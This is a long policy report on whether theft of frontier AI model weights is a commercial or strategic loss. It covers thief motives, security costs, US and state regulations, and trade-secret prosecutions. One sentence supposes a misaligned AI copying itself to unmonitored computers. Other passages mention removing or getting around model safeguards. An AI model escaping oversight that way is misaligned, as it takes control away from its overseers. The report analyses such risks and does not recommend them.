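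Anthropic has its own interest here, and critics accuse it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. But its customers seem to find those models better than the free alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that businesses kept paying premium prices for them despite complaints about cost and restrictions. Some of that money presumably buys hosting and support, so the prices overstate how much better the weights are.

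Distillation may also have fallen short before. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage wrote in early 2025 that he had not seen conclusive proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1. Even if it did, he noted, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

The argument from substitutes is strongest for models that are for sale. If an unreleased model can do something no public model can, such as find new weaknesses in encryption, the nearest substitute may not be good enough.

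### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model also loses its lead as others catch up. According to the research organization Epoch AI, researchers gossip, move between companies and reconstruct other people's methods from public information. Learning that something is possible can also lead other companies to try to copy it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own.

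If a rival would have had an equivalent model in six months anyway, the theft gains it six months. For a company selling chatbots, that is a short-lived commercial advantage, and the developer may have a better product on sale by the time it ends.

But a model does not become less capable when a better one appears. If it could help a group make a known biological weapon in January, it can still do so in December. The short-life argument is therefore much stronger against fears about economic competition than against fears about weapons.

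A few months can also be enough to do lasting damage. A spy agency could use the stolen model to break into networks and keep its access long after the model is out of date. A thief might also stay inside the developer's systems and copy each new model as it appears, keeping its advantage for as long as the intrusion lasted. Catching the thief once could end the copying, because the developer would probably tighten its security.

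### Why a thief would want the weights

A model's owner loses sales only if someone uses the stolen model to compete with it. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that this would be profitable. His list of reasons for theft is informal and, by his own description, hastily written, but it is useful because it separates selling a model from using it. The last column of the table applies this report's distinction between commercial and strategic loss to his list.

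| Possible motive | Banerjee's view | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sell public access to the model | Unprofitable, because the thief lacks chips and economies of scale | Commercial |
| Learn how the developer does its research | Little to learn from weights alone | Commercial, or strategic if it speeds up a rival state's AI program |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Possible uses include mass surveillance and weapons development | Strategic |
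| Sell the weights to another state | Buyers might pay over $100 million, but the real value is doubtful | Depends on what the buyer does |
| Use a model before its release | Valuable if it greatly speeds up AI research | Strategic |
| Publish the weights for ideological reasons | Unlikely for a state, because exposure would be diplomatically costly | Commercial, and strategic if the model is dangerous |

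Banerjee adds a case with no outside thief, in which a misaligned AI copies itself to unmonitored computers. A reader correctly objected that the first two items are really reasons not to steal a model. This matters for the commercial view because those two are the closest to ordinary industrial espionage.

Selling access to a stolen model would fail mainly because the thief would have too few chips. A company with a huge fleet of efficient data centers can serve each customer more cheaply than a thief with a small fleet. Banerjee allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers better performance for its price than anything on the market. Even then, he expects the developer to release its own copy and undercut the thief.

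Selling access could also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a foreign chatbot gave the same response, the developer would know where the model came from. A thief who uses the model privately for espionage or research is much less likely to be caught this way.

The arguments that a thief cannot compete in the market count against the view that theft is mainly a commercial loss. If they are right, the developer loses fewer sales, and more of the remaining damage comes from secret uses by states. The chip argument shows that many thefts would do little commercial harm, but not that they would do little harm overall.

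A shortage of chips limits some strategic uses. Brundage notes that most computing hardware goes to running models, not training them, so a country short of chips could not use a stolen model across its economy. A team doing weapons research or breaking into a few important networks would need to run far fewer copies.

Chip shortages also give a state a reason to steal. Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because China makes too few of its own. Stealing a model's weights would let China skip the training run for that model. Export controls on chips may therefore make theft more attractive, even though they limit what the thief can do afterwards.

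### States that already have the experts

Strong states already employ weapons scientists and hackers, so they may not need a model's help with weapons or hacking. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in 2025, when it excluded targeted state operations from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers.

The best reply to the argument about existing experts is that, in hacking, a model still adds labor, and the Russian group that used Claude to automate its work evidently wanted that. The argument holds up better for known biological weapons, because a state with an established program already knows most of what the model could teach it.

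A related argument accepts that AI will help attackers but denies that governments need to act in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander applies it to criminals who use open-weight models. He thinks their hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, after which everyone would panic and ban the models, or that defenders using AI might prevent the damage altogether. He makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks it would be foolish to wait for it to reveal its intentions.

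Alexander is writing about criminals, whose victims usually find out they were robbed, so a government can learn from the attacks and respond. When a state uses a stolen model for espionage, the victims may not notice for years, and the developer may never learn that it lost the weights. A ban would also not affect a copy already in a foreign data center. His argument is reasonable for tolerating some AI-assisted crime, but it applies poorly to secret use by states.

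### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a broader reason to doubt that having a model changes much by itself. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than technical progress will. This view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

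Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want researchers to ask how to make testing faster, including by changing the institutions that regulate it.

They set out this position without discussing theft, but it has implications for a stolen model. A state would have the model's abilities on the first day but would still have to reorganize its companies, ministries and armed forces to use them. If that took three years and the model was out of date in one, most of the benefit would come from later models. This is a serious problem for the claim that stealing a single model could quickly shift the economic balance between countries.

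The institutional argument matters less for work that a small group can do in secret. A team of hackers does not need a regulator's approval or a new procurement system. A state can also do much of its reorganizing beforehand with open-weight models. One Chinese defense researcher had begun to do this by connecting planning software to a model on an internal network. Once the software and working habits exist, replacing the open model with a stolen one is fairly easy, so the argument is weakest for the states that have prepared most.

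Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to automating its own development. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Thieves who stole agents like these would still need good scientists to decide what to study. However, the tests predate the strongest models of December 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat them regularly as an early warning.

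They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for ways to reduce risk in addition to aligning the models and stopping their spread. Most of all, they want societies to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense. Resilience would help against a stolen model as well as an open one. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off regardless of who attacks it or where they got the model.

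For some dangers, resilience takes too long to build. Amodei shares Google DeepMind's worry about defending against biological weapons and thinks defenses would take years to produce even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. If he is right about biology, slow institutions make theft more worrying, because the defenders are the ones who depend on those institutions.

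### What security costs

Even someone who thinks theft would be a strategic loss might think the measures needed to prevent it would do too much harm. Brundage sets out this view in detail before rejecting it. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to a project, and if a company divides its research into secret compartments, fewer people look at each problem and progress may slow. He does think a measure would be untenable if it slowed a company by 50% or annoyed its researchers enough that they left for a competitor. He also shares Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to requiring security clearances. Extreme measures could, in his words, "eliminate the very advantage that is purportedly being protected".

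Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft would erase the whole lead, and strong security would slow research by 10%. Over a year, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress to security. Counting only the lead, that is worthwhile if security reduces that year's chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a three-month lead, the reduction would have to exceed 40 points. This argument against strong security therefore gets stronger as substitutes improve and the lead shrinks, although the calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model.

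Brundage proposes protecting the weights and accepting that many other secrets will leak. Someone can remember a training method and pass it on in a sentence or two, whereas weights are enormous files that almost nobody needs to handle directly, even among researchers who use the model every day. A company could require several people to approve any transfer out of the data center and allow only certain kinds of data through the center's cables. Staff could still send the model questions and read its answers.

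Brundage points to other valuable things that people protect while using them, such as the private keys that underpin secure websites. These keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a key is a small file that a company can lock inside one device, while a frontier model runs constantly on many chips. Brundage says that confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that many experts consider essential to protecting weights, did not yet work for production-size models when he was writing. He wants governments to help pay for such technology, because competing companies will not spend enough on it alone.

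Peter Jordan raises a more radical objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that securing AI laboratories could make things worse. If anyone could easily steal any model, he says, training one would bring no commercial or military advantage, and few people would invest much in it. Better security could therefore encourage a race by making victory more valuable. But this argument does not support the commercial view, because it depends on a secure lead in AI being worth a great deal to a state. It also offers little guidance on how developers should treat models they have already trained.

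### No line yet, or the wrong kind of line

Critics of the proposed thresholds often treat two different claims as one. The first is that no existing model is capable enough for its theft to be a strategic loss. The second is that thresholds should not be based on capability, however capable models become.

The first claim is about particular models, and a new model could overturn it within months. For example, Anthropic judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short on novel weapons, but by June it was much less sure about Mythos 5. Someone who accepts the claim still has a reason to prepare, because strong security takes years to build. Brundage separates the question of whether some weights are not worth protecting from the question of whether to develop ways to protect others.

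A better model would not refute the second claim. A test of a model's abilities measures the wrong thing if a country's strength in AI depends on how widely it uses the technology, as the open letter argues, or if the thief's identity matters most. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sells premium models to the American government and its defense agencies. The firm concludes that Anthropic is really arguing against capability "in the wrong state's hands", which may be correct as American policy but is not an argument about safety.

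The firm is right that the holder's identity matters, but capability matters too. A strategic loss is always a loss to someone, and China could suffer one if the United States stole a Chinese model. But any thief can do serious harm only with a model that is good enough to help. A threshold can account for both identity and capability if it is based on whether the model would make a particular kind of thief more dangerous, as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies already do for known biological weapons.

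The two claims also lead to different policies. A government that accepts the first should keep testing new models and have stronger security ready. One that accepts the second would spend more on resilience and on helping its own organizations use AI, and would have little reason to change those priorities when a developer announces that its latest model has passed a threshold.

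## How governments have drawn the line

Governments have usually approached the question indirectly, by deciding which models need special treatment. Depending on the official text, the test may be how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do, or who might get hold of it. These tests can give different results for the same model, and a government often gives one reason for concern but uses a different test to decide which models to cover.

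### Weights as something to protect

The *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden signed in October 2024, treats theft as a problem for the state. It says other governments "almost certainly" want to obtain and use American advances in AI for their own national security. It also introduces the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's abilities. These artifacts include a trained model's weights and, in some cases, its training data and code.

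This definition depends on how much someone would save by taking the artifact, so even the weights of a harmless model can qualify. The memorandum separately defines a frontier model as one whose general performance is near the best of its time on public benchmarks or similar assessments. It gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to list the most likely ways that foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain. It also directed the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose critical technical artifacts.

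The memorandum also ordered tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Safety Institute, then the government's main contact with developers, was to test at least two frontier models before release if the companies cooperated. The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behavior, and the ability to automate the development of other models that can do these things. The Department of Energy's nuclear tests would include fine-tuned models where appropriate, which are closer to what a thief could use. But the public text did not require stronger security for a model that did alarmingly well on the tests.

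### A threshold of 10^26 operations

The Biden administration set a threshold in January 2025, a week before it left office, when the Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, extended export controls to the weights of some closed models. The rule cited an intelligence assessment that AI could aid military and intelligence work, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added an economic reason, calling it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

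The rule's threshold measured the computing used to train a model, not any of these harms. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the threshold was 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. The Commerce Department considered the amount of computing a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

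The rule also depended on who would receive the weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, developers could not export covered weights to countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards.

The Commerce Department's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set unusually specific standards for protecting model weights. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country could not have unescorted access to the data center. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface. For a one-terabyte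 file, that covers any connection faster than about half a megabit per second.

Because this was an export rule, it did little to protect weights that a developer kept in the United States. It also exempted open-weight models, so a company could publish weights that it could not otherwise send to a data center in China. This difference is hard to justify if the main fear is that terrorists will get help with weapons, but it makes more sense if the aim was to preserve an American lead without restricting open research.

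The rule's controls on weights never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the storage standards. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress's audit agency concluded that the rule was still legally in force because the department had never completed a formal repeal.

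The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set no threshold for protecting weights. It called for agencies to work with leading developers on defending their AI against hackers and insiders, and to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

### Why regulators count operations

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) explains how computing power became the usual proxy for a model's danger. Export agencies work with thresholds, licenses and inspections, and they can count chips and operations much more easily than they can judge what someone intends to do with a model. Research on scaling gave the proxy some scientific support, because it found that models improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power, data and parameters. Before a training run starts, a developer also knows roughly how much computing power it will use, whereas most tests of ability require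 a trained model.

A 2023 U.S. executive order, since repealed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order cited the risks of weapons and hacking, but its threshold measured only the computation used to train a model.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a developer in January 2027 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 by using about a ninth as many, or 1.1 × 10^25, and the rule would not cover the new model. Distillation creates a similar problem, because a company that trains on another model's outputs can reach a given level of ability with less computing of its own.

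Gupta and Reddie also point to small models that matter in war. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 data center chip. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training a small model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples are a good argument against using computing power to define military AI in general. They are less relevant to theft, because a state doesn't need to steal a frontier model to build these small models, and they may not be able to do what a frontier model can.

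The computing power used to train a model is a much better measure of its commercial value than of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. It approximates what the developer spent and what a thief would save. But two models trained with the same number of operations could differ greatly in how much they would help make a pathogen if one developer removed dangerous biology from the training data.

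Gupta and Reddie argue that this weakness also made the rule easy to abandon. Nobody had specified what a model above 10^26 operations would have to do to count as dangerous, so the Commerce Department did not need to show that such models were safe. It justified dropping the rule by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy, and did not address the risks the rule was supposed to reduce.

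Under one proposed effects-based definition, an AI system would count as weaponized if someone intentionally used it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it had an immediate ability to produce those effects or materially help with them. An ability counts as immediate even if the system needs trivial changes first, so a model whose refusals a thief could easily remove might qualify. Regulators would need continually updated tests to apply this definition, and a "decisive" advantage would be especially hard to test for.

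### A classified threshold for hacking

By June 2026 the American government was using capability as its test. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer models for assessment, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The section of the order that contains these provisions does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

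One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not require developers to secure their weights. It does require appropriate protection against hackers and insiders when a company gives the government early access to a model.

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not describe the contents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs feared a few dominant companies were shaping rules for the whole market.

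Secrecy has some benefit, because publishing the tests would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA most. But it also means that a company outside the process may not know its model is close to the threshold, and the public cannot check whether the models that worry the NSA are better protected than others.

Officials see models in roughly the state a thief could put them in, with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST (2026) says developers frequently give such models to its testing center, CAISI, and its agreements with the developers also support testing in classified settings.

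The NSA may have more influence than the order suggests. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is accurate, the government is in practice exercising a power that the order says it does not create. However, companies may be agreeing to informal requests, as they reportedly did over the cryptography work behind December's warning. VandeHei notes that the companies still handle their own security, so the agency that knows most about what a thief could do with these models apparently does not decide how well to protect them.

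### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department went further. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use them for tasks such as finding zero-days and writing exploits. Anthropic could not identify foreign users on short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

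The letter combined a test of capability with a test of identity, but the two fit poorly. One of its legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the license requirement covered foreign people everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. On June 26 the department exempted those employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the directive entirely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

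Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The department might reply that access is an export because users can distill a model from its answers. But the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it. Access to the weights would probably count as a release of technology, so the government has a firmer legal basis for controlling weights than chatbots. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter.

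*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) accepts that a Mythos-class model whose safeguards failed could give a hostile group real advantages. It still argues that the controls were a mistake, because they taught other countries that access to American AI could disappear overnight. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as available across borders. The paper also argues that the ban kept most of the leading labs' own engineers from using their flagship models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This is overstated, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the letter did not apply to them.

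The episode is good evidence that officials saw these models' hacking ability as a national security matter. They acted because foreigners might get around the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards. But a license requirement controls what Anthropic deliberately provides to others, so it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. As Mayer Brown describes it, the letter did not require Anthropic to improve the security of its weights.

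### Distillation and the identity of the taker

In September 2026, American agencies described distillation, a kind of copying that does not involve taking a model's weights, in national security terms. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that the practice is central to how they develop AI. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

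The advisory sets no capability threshold, and many of the abilities it lists are commercial. DeepSeek took material on legal work and creative writing, and Alibaba took material on customer service. The agencies treat the copying as a security problem because of who is doing it, its scale and the threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Their reasoning is close to the view that broad economic advantage is a form of national power.

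The advisory lists GPT-5 among the source models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both, so its data could only have gone into later versions. The claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying is also fairly weak, since knowing about the copying is different from ordering it.

The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bill in Congress would have NIST write guidance on the problem. One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. That is mainly a commercial argument, although the sponsor would presumably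 say that the country's security depends on the companies' success.

### Duties to guard the weights

American states have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to protect their weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The law also requires them to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service could use a stolen model for years without the theft meeting that definition.

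New York's legislature originally set a lower bar. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, counted a theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in 2027.

Illinois has a more direct requirement, which also starts in 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the state's governor signed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of model weights, tampering and unauthorized access.

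The European Union uses both a computing threshold and an assessment of likely thieves. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and regulators have been able to enforce the rules for such models since August 2026. The act's voluntary code of practice asks each company to set a security goal that states which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outside groups, and it must take into account the model's current and expected abilities. This resembles the RAND approach, but each company chooses how capable an attacker to defend against beyond that minimum.

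The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Depending on how a company compares the two, this could wrongly exempt a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

China has focused mainly on what AI services do at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that every public-facing service must pass a government security assessment before release, and that companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025. These reviews are not mainly about theft. But in October 2026 China published draft export controls on AI technologies, so it too now wants to keep some of its AI from others.

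Some developers want the law to be clearer. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the federal government regulate companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the diffusion rule's threshold. To be covered, a company would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and says it may eventually make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

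Under the proposal, any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was injured. The company would have to report it to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it. This clearly improves on California's definition, because the government would learn of a discovered theft before the thief had hurt anyone. The proposal would also require companies to report the theft of outdated models, but an unnecessary report does little harm compared with missing a serious theft.

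Anthropic also wants the law to require a security program that covers insiders as well as outside attackers, with regular tests by people who try to break in. The program would have to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". That principle is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify how to apply it. It lists weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research as the main risks, but not how capable a model must be in each area before it needs protection against states. A company could comply and still decide this for itself, much as it does now.

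Congress has considered giving the government more control over such decisions. A House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Blocking a release, like OpenAI's delay of Astra, would not make the weights any safer from theft.

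*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the government define a scale of danger levels and the safeguards each level requires. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months and base it on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers could use the scale to determine when their weights need state-level protection. It would be harder to keep current than the categories for nuclear material, because an update can give an AI model new abilities.

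## Trade secret crime or national security offense

Most of these laws impose duties on developers. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would instead face criminal law, and American prosecutors would probably start with the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The act made it a crime to steal trade secrets and created a more serious crime, economic espionage, for thefts meant to benefit a foreign government. The two crimes differ in whom the thief meant to help, not in whether the loss was commercial or strategic, and prosecutors can prove either without showing that the stolen technology was dangerous.

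### What prosecutors must prove

Both crimes cover copying, even if the developer still has its weights. They also cover anyone who buys or keeps a secret knowing it was stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, sets out the elements of both crimes, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties.

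| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one |
| Thief's state of mind about the benefit | Intends it | Intends it or knows it will happen |
| Injury to the owner | Thief must intend it or know it will happen | Not required |
| Link to trade | Secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
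| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

In ordinary trade secret cases, the benefit must be economic under *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court's instruction for economic espionage, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, accepts "any manner of benefit", which would include a military one. A company can be a foreign "instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Stealing weights for a Chinese AI company could therefore be economic espionage, but prosecutors would have to show that the state's role in the company was substantial.

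The weights of a closed model should easily qualify as a trade secret, which is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not have it. Published weights fail both tests. Measures can be reasonable and still fall far short of state-level protection. To show that Google had met the standard, prosecutors listed security guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins and records of employees' activity on the network.

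An unreleased model that a company uses only for its own research would probably have the required link to trade if it helps develop products for sale. Congress widened the law's wording in 2012, after an appeals court threw out the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer earlier that year. The court did so partly because the bank never meant to sell the trading software he had copied.

The act measures a theft mainly by its monetary value. A company convicted of stealing a trade secret can be fined up to three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided. For a model that cost $200 million to develop, the fine could reach $600 million, whether or not the model can design pathogens.

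### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known American prosecution over stolen AI technology involved internal Google documents rather than model weights. Google hired the defendant, Ding, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Less than a month after he began copying, a young Chinese company offered him a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document for colleagues included the claim that they had experience with Google's computing platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

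The indictment lists seven categories of stolen secrets. They cover the design of Google's own AI chips and the machines built around them, its systems for using another company's chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes this hardware work together. These secrets could help someone build a data center for training large models, but would not let anyone run Google's Gemini.

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty of all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Washington think tank FDD celebrated the verdict in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

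The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier rejected Ding's argument that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored the theft or received the secrets. He held that it is enough for the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit such a government, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors had charged Ding over copying that ended in April 2023, and their best evidence about the Chinese government dated from the following autumn and winter. In November he circulated a presentation citing China's national AI policies. In December he applied to a state talent program, and an internal memo described plans to sell to government agencies.

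At a hearing in June, Chhabria doubted that a jury could infer from those events what Ding had intended in April. Prosecutors replied that his download of the same files to a laptop in December was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria answered that they had not made this argument to the jury. On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

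The ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two defense lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the case shows how a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. That makes sense, because it is hard to conclude that someone who seems to be improvising had a long-standing plan to help a foreign state.

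The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal of this kind, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the standard is demanding. It describes what remains as a theft case, "serious but ordinary". The strategic value of Google's documents does not explain the change from an espionage case to a theft case, because they were as useful to China after the ruling as before.

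The timing problem would be smaller for someone who stole weights and then sold them to a foreign agency. The law also covers sending a trade secret to someone without permission, so prosecutors could charge the sale even if the thief had no buyer in mind when copying the file. There was no sign that Ding intended to give Google's secrets to anyone in the Chinese government.

### A white pigment and a missile detector

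Older cases show even more clearly that the choice of offense does not depend on how much the technology matters to national security. Walter Liew, a California engineer, sold DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to a Chinese state-owned group. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, he was convicted under the Economic Espionage Act and sentenced to 15 years in prison.

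Chenguang Gong, another California engineer, took technology designed to detect nuclear missile launches, track hypersonic missiles and help American fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of ordinary trade secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The sentences in the two cases are not directly comparable, because a plea partly reflects what both sides were willing to accept. Still, the theft of missile-detection technology can be charged as ordinary trade secret theft, while the pigment case was economic espionage because of who the customer was.

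Hacking tools, the closest existing equivalent to a model that writes exploits, can also be ordinary trade secrets. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defense contractor, stole eight exploits for previously unknown software flaws. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The exploits went to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

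The State Department then sanctioned the broker under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the first use of that law according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Unlike the two criminal offenses, the sanctions depend on the theft's consequences. The law covers significant thefts that have contributed to, or are reasonably likely to lead to, a significant threat to the national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability of the United States. Stealing a dangerous model would meet that test, but so might stealing a harmless but valuable one, because a threat to economic health is enough.

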